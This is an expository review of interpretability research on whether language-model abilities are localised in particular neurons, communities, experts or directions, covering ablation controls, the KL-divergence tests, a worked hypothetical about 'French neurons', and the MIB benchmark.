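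The 28 addition neurons in layer 18, described in the last section, do much of the computation for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues repeated the search for each kind of question, with a cut-off they chose by eye. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours, were among the 28 for ordinary sums. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with calendar and clock questions limited to one full cycle.

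| Questions | Intact model | 28 neurons off | Rest of layer 18's MLP off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons are nearly sufficient within their layer, but every other layer was working normally. The accuracy that remains without the 28 must come from elsewhere in the model.

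As the sum increases, the activation of each of these neurons rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None of them stands for a month or a particular sum. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate that the answer is even, and those with period 10 that it ends in 2. In principle, the period of 100 alone could identify the answer, but 22 and 23 are only a hundredth of a cycle apart at that period, compared with half a cycle at a period of 2. When the researchers zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

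The unit here is an operation that is narrower than arithmetic but broader than any one of the four tasks. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, in one model, so their results don't show whether the same neurons help with subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July.

### Many rules for one sum

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* compares even narrower tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It identifies the 200 most important neurons for each operator in each of 16 middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B. About 45 per cent of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, and the rest are shared with at least one other operator.

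Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond because the first number is even. Many of the neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because it fits many patterns. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". It matches 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one pattern.

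If this is right, switching off all the neurons for one pattern should mainly harm the problems that fit it. When the researchers did this, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other problems. The researchers listed the patterns by looking at activations, so the analysis still relies on human categories, though on a smaller scale, as the paper acknowledges. This account also partly overlaps with the previous one, since a neuron with a period of 10 could equally be described as following a rule about the last digit.

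If a model does a task using many small rules, it should use partly different neurons for each example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists made up a median of 3.9 per cent of each list. When they listed whole attention heads and MLPs instead, the figure was 88.6 per cent.

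The few neurons that recurred were fairly specific to their task, because zeroing them harmed it far more than zeroing another task's neurons did. The heads and MLPs were not specific. With one attribution method, performance on a task fell only 0.7 percentage points more when the researchers zeroed its own components than when they zeroed another task's. The 3.9 per cent figure probably understates how much the examples have in common, since each list has more than 20,000 neurons and many must have tiny effects. Still, the model seems to handle the examples we label "addition" in partly different ways.

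### Kinds of agreement

Some human categories match the way models divide their work more closely. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 grammatical rules from BLiMP in seven models. For each rule, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activations were most reliably larger for grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones. As in AlKhamissi and colleagues' search for a language network, these units are single numbers in the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

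Two rules about agreement between determiners and nouns shared an average of 68.9 per cent of their units, and two rules about agreement between subjects and verbs shared 40.3 per cent, where chance would give 1 per cent. Different kinds of agreement shared between 15 and 23 per cent with each other, and 6 to 8 per cent with other rules. The models seem to handle two rules about quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few") separately, although linguists group them together. These rules shared only 2.1 per cent of their units, less than they shared with rules from other categories.

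Part of the overlap may have little to do with grammar. The researchers also replaced words with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning without breaking a grammatical rule. The units that responded to this change shared 13.3 per cent with the agreement units, not far below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, which was 15 per cent.

The pattern was weaker in other languages. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22 to 26 per cent of their units, but they also shared 16 to 19 per cent with other rules. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say the finding holds in Chinese, but different kinds of Chinese agreement shared only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. Rules of the same kind overlapped in Chinese, so the evidence supports narrower categories than "agreement". Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for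 subject-verb agreement (correlation 0.46).

Zeroing a rule's units lowered accuracy on that rule by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. This shows that the units matter for individual rules, but not that different kinds of agreement depend on the units they share. The researchers describe their analysis as mainly correlational.

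### Grouping neurons before naming them

All of these studies begin with prompts that people have sorted by type. Arora and colleagues, who found circuits as sparse in neurons as in learned features, also started from chosen behaviours. Shilov and colleagues instead look for groups of neurons that repeatedly become important together on ordinary text, then ask what each group does.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The search has three steps:

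1. They score every neuron at the last token of each prompt and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. If $h$ is a neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token, the score is
$$a = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|.$$
2. They draw a graph in which two neurons are linked if they appear together on the prompts' lists much more often than chance would predict.
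3. They run an algorithm called Leiden, which divides the graph into groups of strongly linked neurons, known as communities.

The second step has to correct for how often each neuron appears on the lists. If two unrelated neurons each appear on the lists for 10,000 prompts out of ten million, they would appear together about 10 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. Shilov and colleagues require the count to be at least 8 standard deviations above the expected number, so 36 joint appearances would be enough to link two such neurons. Two neurons that each appear on a million lists would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, and 101,000 joint appearances would not be enough to link them.

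The algorithm also needs a resolution setting. Higher resolutions split the graph into smaller, more tightly linked groups. The researchers ran it at six resolutions, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were important on more than a fifth of prompts.

The groups found this way are only candidates, so the researchers tested them on another ten million prompts. Each test changes the activations at the last token and measures how far the model's predictions move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

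$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ in the intact model, and $q(w)$ is its probability after the change. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. If there were only two possible tokens, lowering the probability of the first from 0.90 to 0.62 would give a divergence of 0.20, and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.33 would give 0.71.

Let $C$ be a community and $S$ some of the layers it spans. The community explains a prompt within those layers if it passes three tests:

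$$\begin{aligned}
\text{community necessity:}\quad & D(p \,\|\, p^{-C_S}) \ge 0.7\\
\text{layer necessity:}\quad & D(p \,\|\, p^{-S}) \ge 0.7\\
\text{sufficiency:}\quad & D(p \,\|\, p^{C|S}) \le 0.2
\end{aligned}$$

For $p^{-C_S}$, the researchers zero the community's neurons in $S$. For $p^{-S}$, they zero every MLP neuron in $S$ except the always-on ones. For $p^{C|S}$, they do the same but also leave the community's neurons unchanged. Without the layer test, any group of neurons would count as "sufficient" in a layer that contributed nothing to a prediction, because zeroing the other neurons would do no harm.

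### Six neurons and the word after "an"

One of the communities makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended with "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changes from "essential" to "crucial" when the community is removed.

The researchers then tested six of the community's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on those prompts. Zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they instead kept the six and four always-on neurons and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The prompts that depended least on the six included common expressions such as "to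 give you an example", where the model can presumably predict the right word in other ways.

Zeroing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons gave a divergence of 3.15, less than zeroing only the always-on neurons did. Perhaps other neurons in these layers make words such as "crucial" more likely, and nothing counteracts them once the always-on neurons are zeroed.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They turned off all other MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones.

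| Neurons left on | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Several neurons promote the same outcome with different strengths, and that outcome is nearly certain well before all of them have contributed. This happens easily because reducing a large lead barely changes the softmax probability. If words starting with a vowel lead a single rival by 8 points, their probability is 0.9997, and losing 3 of those points lowers it only to 0.993.

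Ablating these neurons one at a time would therefore miss all six. But other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the communities do, and how often

The search found thousands of communities. The table shows a few, with the model's most likely next token before and after the researchers zeroed each one.

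| What the group does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Detects a plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
| Adds | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiplies | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Completes "each other" | 6 | "often come together to help" | each | their |

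The multiplication group also contributes to division and to converting kilometres into miles so, like the addition neurons, it is involved in several tasks that we name separately.

For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 8.7 per cent, a single community passed in at least four layers together, and for 3.3 per cent, in at least twelve. Some communities would pass by luck, because the researchers tried many communities and many sets of layers on each prompt. To measure this effect, they ran a smaller version of the experiment in which they shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. At least one shuffled community passed in at least one layer for 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real communities.

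So the method finds something real, but only for about one prompt in ten. Even then, it may explain only one layer's contribution, while the attention heads and the other layers work as usual. Shilov and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gaps. The data may contain too few examples of an operation, attribution may miss its neurons, or the algorithm may fail to group them. The model may also spread some operations over too many neurons for any small group to be sufficient.

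They had another language model classify 5,281 communities from one resolution. Common phrases were the largest class, at 42.3 per cent of communities. Grammar made up only 2.9 per cent of communities but 15.3 per cent of the explained prompts, because a few communities for agreement apply to a lot of text. Retrieval and computation together accounted for 2.9 per cent. Some labels may be wrong, but most of what the method finds is clearly much narrower than a benchmark task.

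### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have a division of work built in. Their MLPs are called experts, and a small component called the router chooses only some of them to process each token. The designers don't decide what each expert is for, so these models show how training divides the work.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts are fine-grained task specialists. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three models, using the passages where each expert added most to the residual stream. One expert in OLMoE-1B-7B closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Another completes the endings of chemical names.

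A second language model then used each description to pick out the passages that activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and answering "yes" every time would give 0.67. Herbst and colleagues also generated new sentences from the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. For these sentences, the described expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so a randomly chosen expert would be among them one time in eight. This is good evidence for the descriptions, but they measured only direct contributions and didn't switch the experts off.

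To test whether experts specialize in broad domains or narrow roles, the researchers grouped the vocabulary into as few as 10 and as many as 5,000 clusters, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some of this increase is expected, because small clusters can reveal differences that large ones average away. But an expert that promoted all the vocabulary of biology evenly would show little increase, so the result is still evidence against specialization in broad domains.

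An expert that isn't devoted to one broad domain might still have several narrow roles. For each expert, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found the 20 learned features that best predict when the router picks it, then grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters (*RouterInterp*). An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for random features. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but most seem to combine several unrelated roles, much as polysemantic neurons do.

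Both studies include OLMoE, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of evidence might, because Herbst and colleagues described each expert from its 20 strongest passages, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what predicts its use in general. Single neurons also seem more specialized when researchers examine only their strongest activations.

Some experts may not specialise by subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that the same small group of experts receives most of the routing in every subject of a broad knowledge test. This group seems to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle knowledge of particular subjects.

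### Thresholds and single predictions

Grouping neurons without naming a task removes one human choice but leaves several others. Shilov and colleagues chose how many neurons to keep per layer, how strong a link must be, and how finely to divide the graph (the resolution). The best single resolution explained 5.7 per cent of prompts, six together explained 10.3 per cent, and fourteen explained 10.4 per cent. Adding resolutions beyond six therefore barely changed the total, but the boundaries of a particular group still depend on the resolution. At any one resolution, a neuron can also belong to only one group, even if the model uses it for several operations. They also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to involve few neurons, so human categories had some influence on the search.

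These choices make it risky to treat the list of communities as a list of the model's actual operations. They don't undermine the "an" group, which worked on thousands of prompts that the researchers had selected only by their last word.

The bias towards small operations is harder to remove. The method scores neurons by their effect on one token and intervenes only at the last position, so it favours neurons that decide the next word. Even for a simple sum, it misses neurons that process the numbers at earlier positions. The limit of 128 neurons also excludes any group as large as Huang and colleagues' list of about 490 for school mathematics. Failing to find a "mathematics" community is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks one.

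Starting from named capabilities creates the opposite bias. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) group sparse autoencoder features by how they respond to datasets collected for different capabilities, then link the resulting 270 groups to those capabilities. Suppressing the groups linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did, so the links have some basis in what the model does. But features grouped by their responses to capability datasets are likely to form groups that look like capabilities, just as neurons grouped by their effect on the next token are likely to form groups that look like rules for choosing it.

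A fairer search would score neurons over whole answers without sorting the prompts by subject. Huang and colleagues' attribution score already covers every token of a worked solution, and Shilov and colleagues' graph could link the neurons that recur across solutions to all kinds of problems. If the model has a group of neurons for mathematics in general, this search should reveal it.

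## What must a localisation claim show?

Researchers have made several arguments against localisation claims, and each works against only some of them. Niu and colleagues showed that a method for finding knowledge neurons also finds neurons for "these" and "those". If a method finds neurons for almost anything, finding some is weak evidence that they store knowledge, though they may still affect the answer. Hase and colleagues showed that edits also work in layers that causal tracing doesn't identify. This counts against the claim that a fact can be changed in only one place, but not against the claim that the traced layer helps recall it.

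A location can also move when the wording of the prompt changes, as Chen and colleagues found for neurons. In a small causal tracing example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for "Paris" was at layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 after "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 after a third wording. This is a bigger problem for ROME, which has to edit one particular layer, than for a claim about a range of layers.

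Other arguments change what researchers try to localise or the unit they localise it to. Huang and colleagues argued that researchers should localise capabilities rather than facts. Arora and colleagues argued that earlier studies used the wrong unit because they measured the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Such a change doesn't refute the earlier claim, and the new claim needs its own evidence.

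### Three meanings of "localised"

Some researchers think much of the disagreement is about definitions. They distinguish representational localisation (reading the information out of a small set of units), causal localisation (changing the behaviour by intervening on a small set of units) and editable localisation (changing the behaviour by editing a small region of the weights, without changing unrelated behaviour).

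Each kind of localisation claim has a weaker and a stronger form. Suppose that ten neurons predict the sentiment of a review with 90 per cent accuracy, but most other sets of ten neurons reach 88 per cent. Researchers can then read sentiment from those ten neurons, but it isn't concentrated in them. Claims about editing need a similar comparison, in which the same method makes equally large changes in other regions. Some editing methods store new facts in a separate memory and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a successful edit may not identify any location inside the model.

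Separating the three meanings resolves some disputes. For example, an edit that works where the causal trace is weak contradicts the trace only if the causal and editable locations have to be the same. Similarly, the findings of Armstrong and colleagues only appear to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, because one team measured activity and the other measured effects.

But we can't tell from the definitions whether the causal and editable locations coincide in a given model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing scores and editing success across layers had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen, and the correlation was only 0.33. Two other localisation methods agreed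 closely with causal tracing in both models, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the other disputes also remain empirical, because both sides use the word in the same sense. Clearer definitions would make these disputes easier to state, but only experiments can settle them. Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues disagree about whether different wordings of a fact depend on the same neurons. Huang and colleagues contrast facts with capabilities using attribution for both, but they averaged over many examples only for capabilities, which is the comparison's main weakness. Guo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree about whether restricting an edit to a particular region helps remove knowledge.

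### Fifty neurons for translation

The three meanings are also useful as part of a checklist for stating a claim. Suppose a researcher zeroes 50 neurons in a model the size of Llama-7B and sees its translation accuracy fall from 80 to 30 per cent. The researcher announces that "these 50 neurons do translation". A full statement of the claim would include the following:

| What to state | For the 50 neurons |
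|---|---|
| The object and the prompts that test it | Translating English sentences into French after the words "Translate into French:" |
| The meaning of "localised" | Causal, and only necessity |
| The unit | MLP neurons, measured after the nonlinearity |
| The budget, or how many units the claim allows | 50 of 352,000 neurons |
| The procedure | Integrated gradients averaged over 1,000 sentences, then zero ablation, with a bilingual judge marking each translation |

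Stated this way, the claim is only that the model needs these neurons to translate English into French after one particular instruction. The claim also holds only for this budget, since a larger budget can give a different result, as it did for Onami and colleagues.

The usual control is to zero random sets of the same size. If $r$ of $N$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the chance that a random set would do so is roughly

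$$p = \frac{r + 1}{N + 1}.$$

With 20 random sets, $p$ can't be lower than 1/21 (about 0.048), even if none of them does any damage, so a researcher needs hundreds of sets to show that a result is rare.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) compared neurons chosen for elements of Python, such as the for loop, with hundreds of random sets of neurons. For each of 16 elements, Wilam zeroed the 5 per cent of a code model's neurons that responded most strongly to it. At the end of the model's main training, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing an average random set did, which made the right token about a third less probable. The chosen set did more damage than the average random set for 14 of the 16 elements, but it did more damage than all 320 random sets for only 8.

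The average was misleading because a few random sets included neurons that the model relies on heavily. Suppose losing one neuron does great damage. A random 5 per cent of the neurons will include it one time in 20, so about 10 of 200 random sets will do great damage and the other 190 will do little. The average describes neither group, and the standard deviation depends mostly on the 10 extreme sets, so it is better to rank the chosen set among the random ones, as the formula above does.

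Random sets of 50 neurons have the opposite problem. As with the keystone neurons, nearly all of these sets will miss the critical neuron, so removing them will seem to do little harm. Removing the translation neurons could do more harm than removing a random set just because they are more active or sit in more influential layers. A fairer control set swaps each chosen neuron for another from the same layer with a similar average activation on the same sentences.

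Matching for activation matters because, as Wilam puts it, "ablation rewards size". In the Python experiment, Wilam had measured each neuron's response relative to its usual activity at similar tokens and positions. Without this adjustment, the method selected neurons whose activations were large partly because of the position in the prompt. Zeroing these neurons did more damage (0.73 nats above the random average, compared with 0.40), so a worse selection can produce a bigger effect.

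The researcher now tests the 50 neurons on new sentences, new wordings and other abilities, with 200 matched sets as the control. The table gives invented accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Intact model | 50 chosen neurons off | Matched neurons off, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, sentences from the search | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| English to French, new sentences and wordings | 80 | 38 | 69 |
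| English to German | 76 | 68 | 67 |
| French to English | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| Continuing a story in French | 88 | 41 | 78 |
| Continuing a story in English | 90 | 82 | 83 |
| Sums in digits | 60 | 55 | 55 |

On new sentences, ablating the chosen neurons lowers the score by 42 points and ablating the matched ones lowers it by 11, a difference of 31 points. If none of the 200 matched sets lowers the score as much as the chosen neurons do, $p$ is 1/201, or 0.005. The chosen neurons clearly matter, and the result doesn't depend on the original sentences.

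These neurons are better described as ones the model needs to write French than as translation neurons. Zeroing them badly harms French writing that involves no translation, but it does no more harm than zeroing matched neurons when the model translates into German or out of French. If the researcher had tested only sums and English stories, the neurons would have looked specific to translation. The most useful controls are abilities that share part of the task, and a double dissociation would help rule out the possibility that French is just easier to damage.

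Wilam used a similar control to separate Python's for loop from the word "for", subtracting each neuron's response to the word in comments, strings and names, where it doesn't start a loop. The neurons chosen for the for loop and for another use of "for", inside a list, overlapped by only about a quarter. Repeating the search for the loop with new prompts gave an overlap of 87 per cent, so noise can't explain the low overlap between the two uses.

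### What the neurons contribute

Even a well-controlled ablation does not show what the French neurons do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the operation it performs. Barez and colleagues add that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

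Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. This happens because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate loss reflects more than the region's own contribution.

Ablation in a language model resembles the sudden silencing, because the rest of the network keeps its weights. To imitate the recovery, researchers would have to retrain the model with the neurons switched off. Huang and colleagues came close when they trained GPT-J with its "mathematics neurons" off, and the model still improved on GSM8K.

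Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what operation it might perform and testing the predictions that follow. For example, the French neurons might choose the output language, or they might supply French words once other parts of the model have chosen it. A researcher could record these neurons' activations while the model translates into French, then insert them while it translates into German. Most of the answers should come out entirely in French if the neurons choose the language, whereas the answers should be German sentences with some French words if the neurons only supply words.

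The role of one component can also depend on another. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the delay ended. Silencing only one side wouldn't have shown that each side could keep the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers can test for such dependence in a model by ablating components in combination, as Shilov and colleagues did with the six neurons for "an".

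Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still read out details of an animal's task after excluding every neuron selective for those details, so the joint activity of the other neurons must also have carried the information. The history of face cells, which respond strongly to faces, shows why finding a selective neuron isn't enough. Scientists first offered these cells as an explanation of how the brain represents objects. Later interventions confirmed that the cells affect the perception of faces, but didn't explain what they compute.

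The researcher with 50 French neurons should therefore test some larger and smaller units. Other neurons might still reveal the output language after the ablation, or a single direction across the layer might control it better than the 50 neurons. Some units may also be easier to reproduce than others. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders may learn different features that still occupy the same subspaces. But they offer principles and examples, not new experiments, and they don't say how many other units a researcher has to try.

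### A shared test for localisation methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides common tests for comparing units and methods. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The main tasks are working out who received something in a sentence, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

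Everyone uses the same pairs of original and altered prompts, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. Mueller and colleagues also argue that a model should be able to do a task before researchers try to explain how. This rule would have excluded Huang and colleagues' attempt to erase mathematical ability from a model that scored zero on GSM8K.

To compare units of different kinds, the benchmark needs a common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues count each connection in proportion to how much of its source the circuit includes:

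$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{\text{units of } u \text{ in the circuit}}{\text{all units of } u}.$$

Suppose an MLP has 4,096 output numbers and 20 connections to later components. Including the whole MLP adds 20 to the circuit's size, while including only 205 of its output numbers, about 5%, adds about 1. This makes circuit sizes comparable, but a unit here is one number in a component's output, the kind of measurement Arora and colleagues objected to.

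For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. They measure each circuit's faithfulness $f$ much as Hanna and colleagues did. One of their scores is the average distance from a perfect value of 1 across all sizes:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of connections included and 0 is the best score. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which uses integrated gradients, scores between 0.00 and 0.22.

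These scores are less informative about small circuits than they seem. A method would score about 0.1 if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 10 per cent of the connections, and then matched the model perfectly. To check whether methods find the right connections, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit. The same integrated gradients method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the most accurate method.

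The tests for variables compare units more directly. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If some units hold only the carried 1, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the expected result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Learned directions | Single coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
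|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the right option | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying a one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. They used the same training procedure to select coordinates and features, so neither had an advantage in selection. The score depends only on whether the swap works, not on how many units it changes, so it doesn't show that a few coordinates are enough.

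To check specificity, half the questions in the test for countries ask about something else, such as the city's continent or language, and the swap should not change those answers. Swapping the whole vector changes everything about the city, so it can get only about half the cases right. The poor results for carrying may have a different cause. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models might not have a carrying variable at all, in which case no unit could locate it.

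Learned directions did best, but they are the only units in the table that researchers trained to fit the variable. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that more flexible, nonlinear methods raised the score for countries from 58 to 70. They warn that a method this flexible may learn to compute the variable itself, even if the model doesn't. An equal budget should therefore cover the amount of training as well as the number of units. Applying the same training to a model with random weights would be a useful control, as it would be for autoencoders.

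The benchmark has no task as broad as translation or mathematics, and apart from the questions about cities, it doesn't test whether the located units also matter for anything else. If it included English-to-French translation, a circuit containing the 50 neurons could get an excellent score, but the result wouldn't show that those neurons are needed for all French writing.
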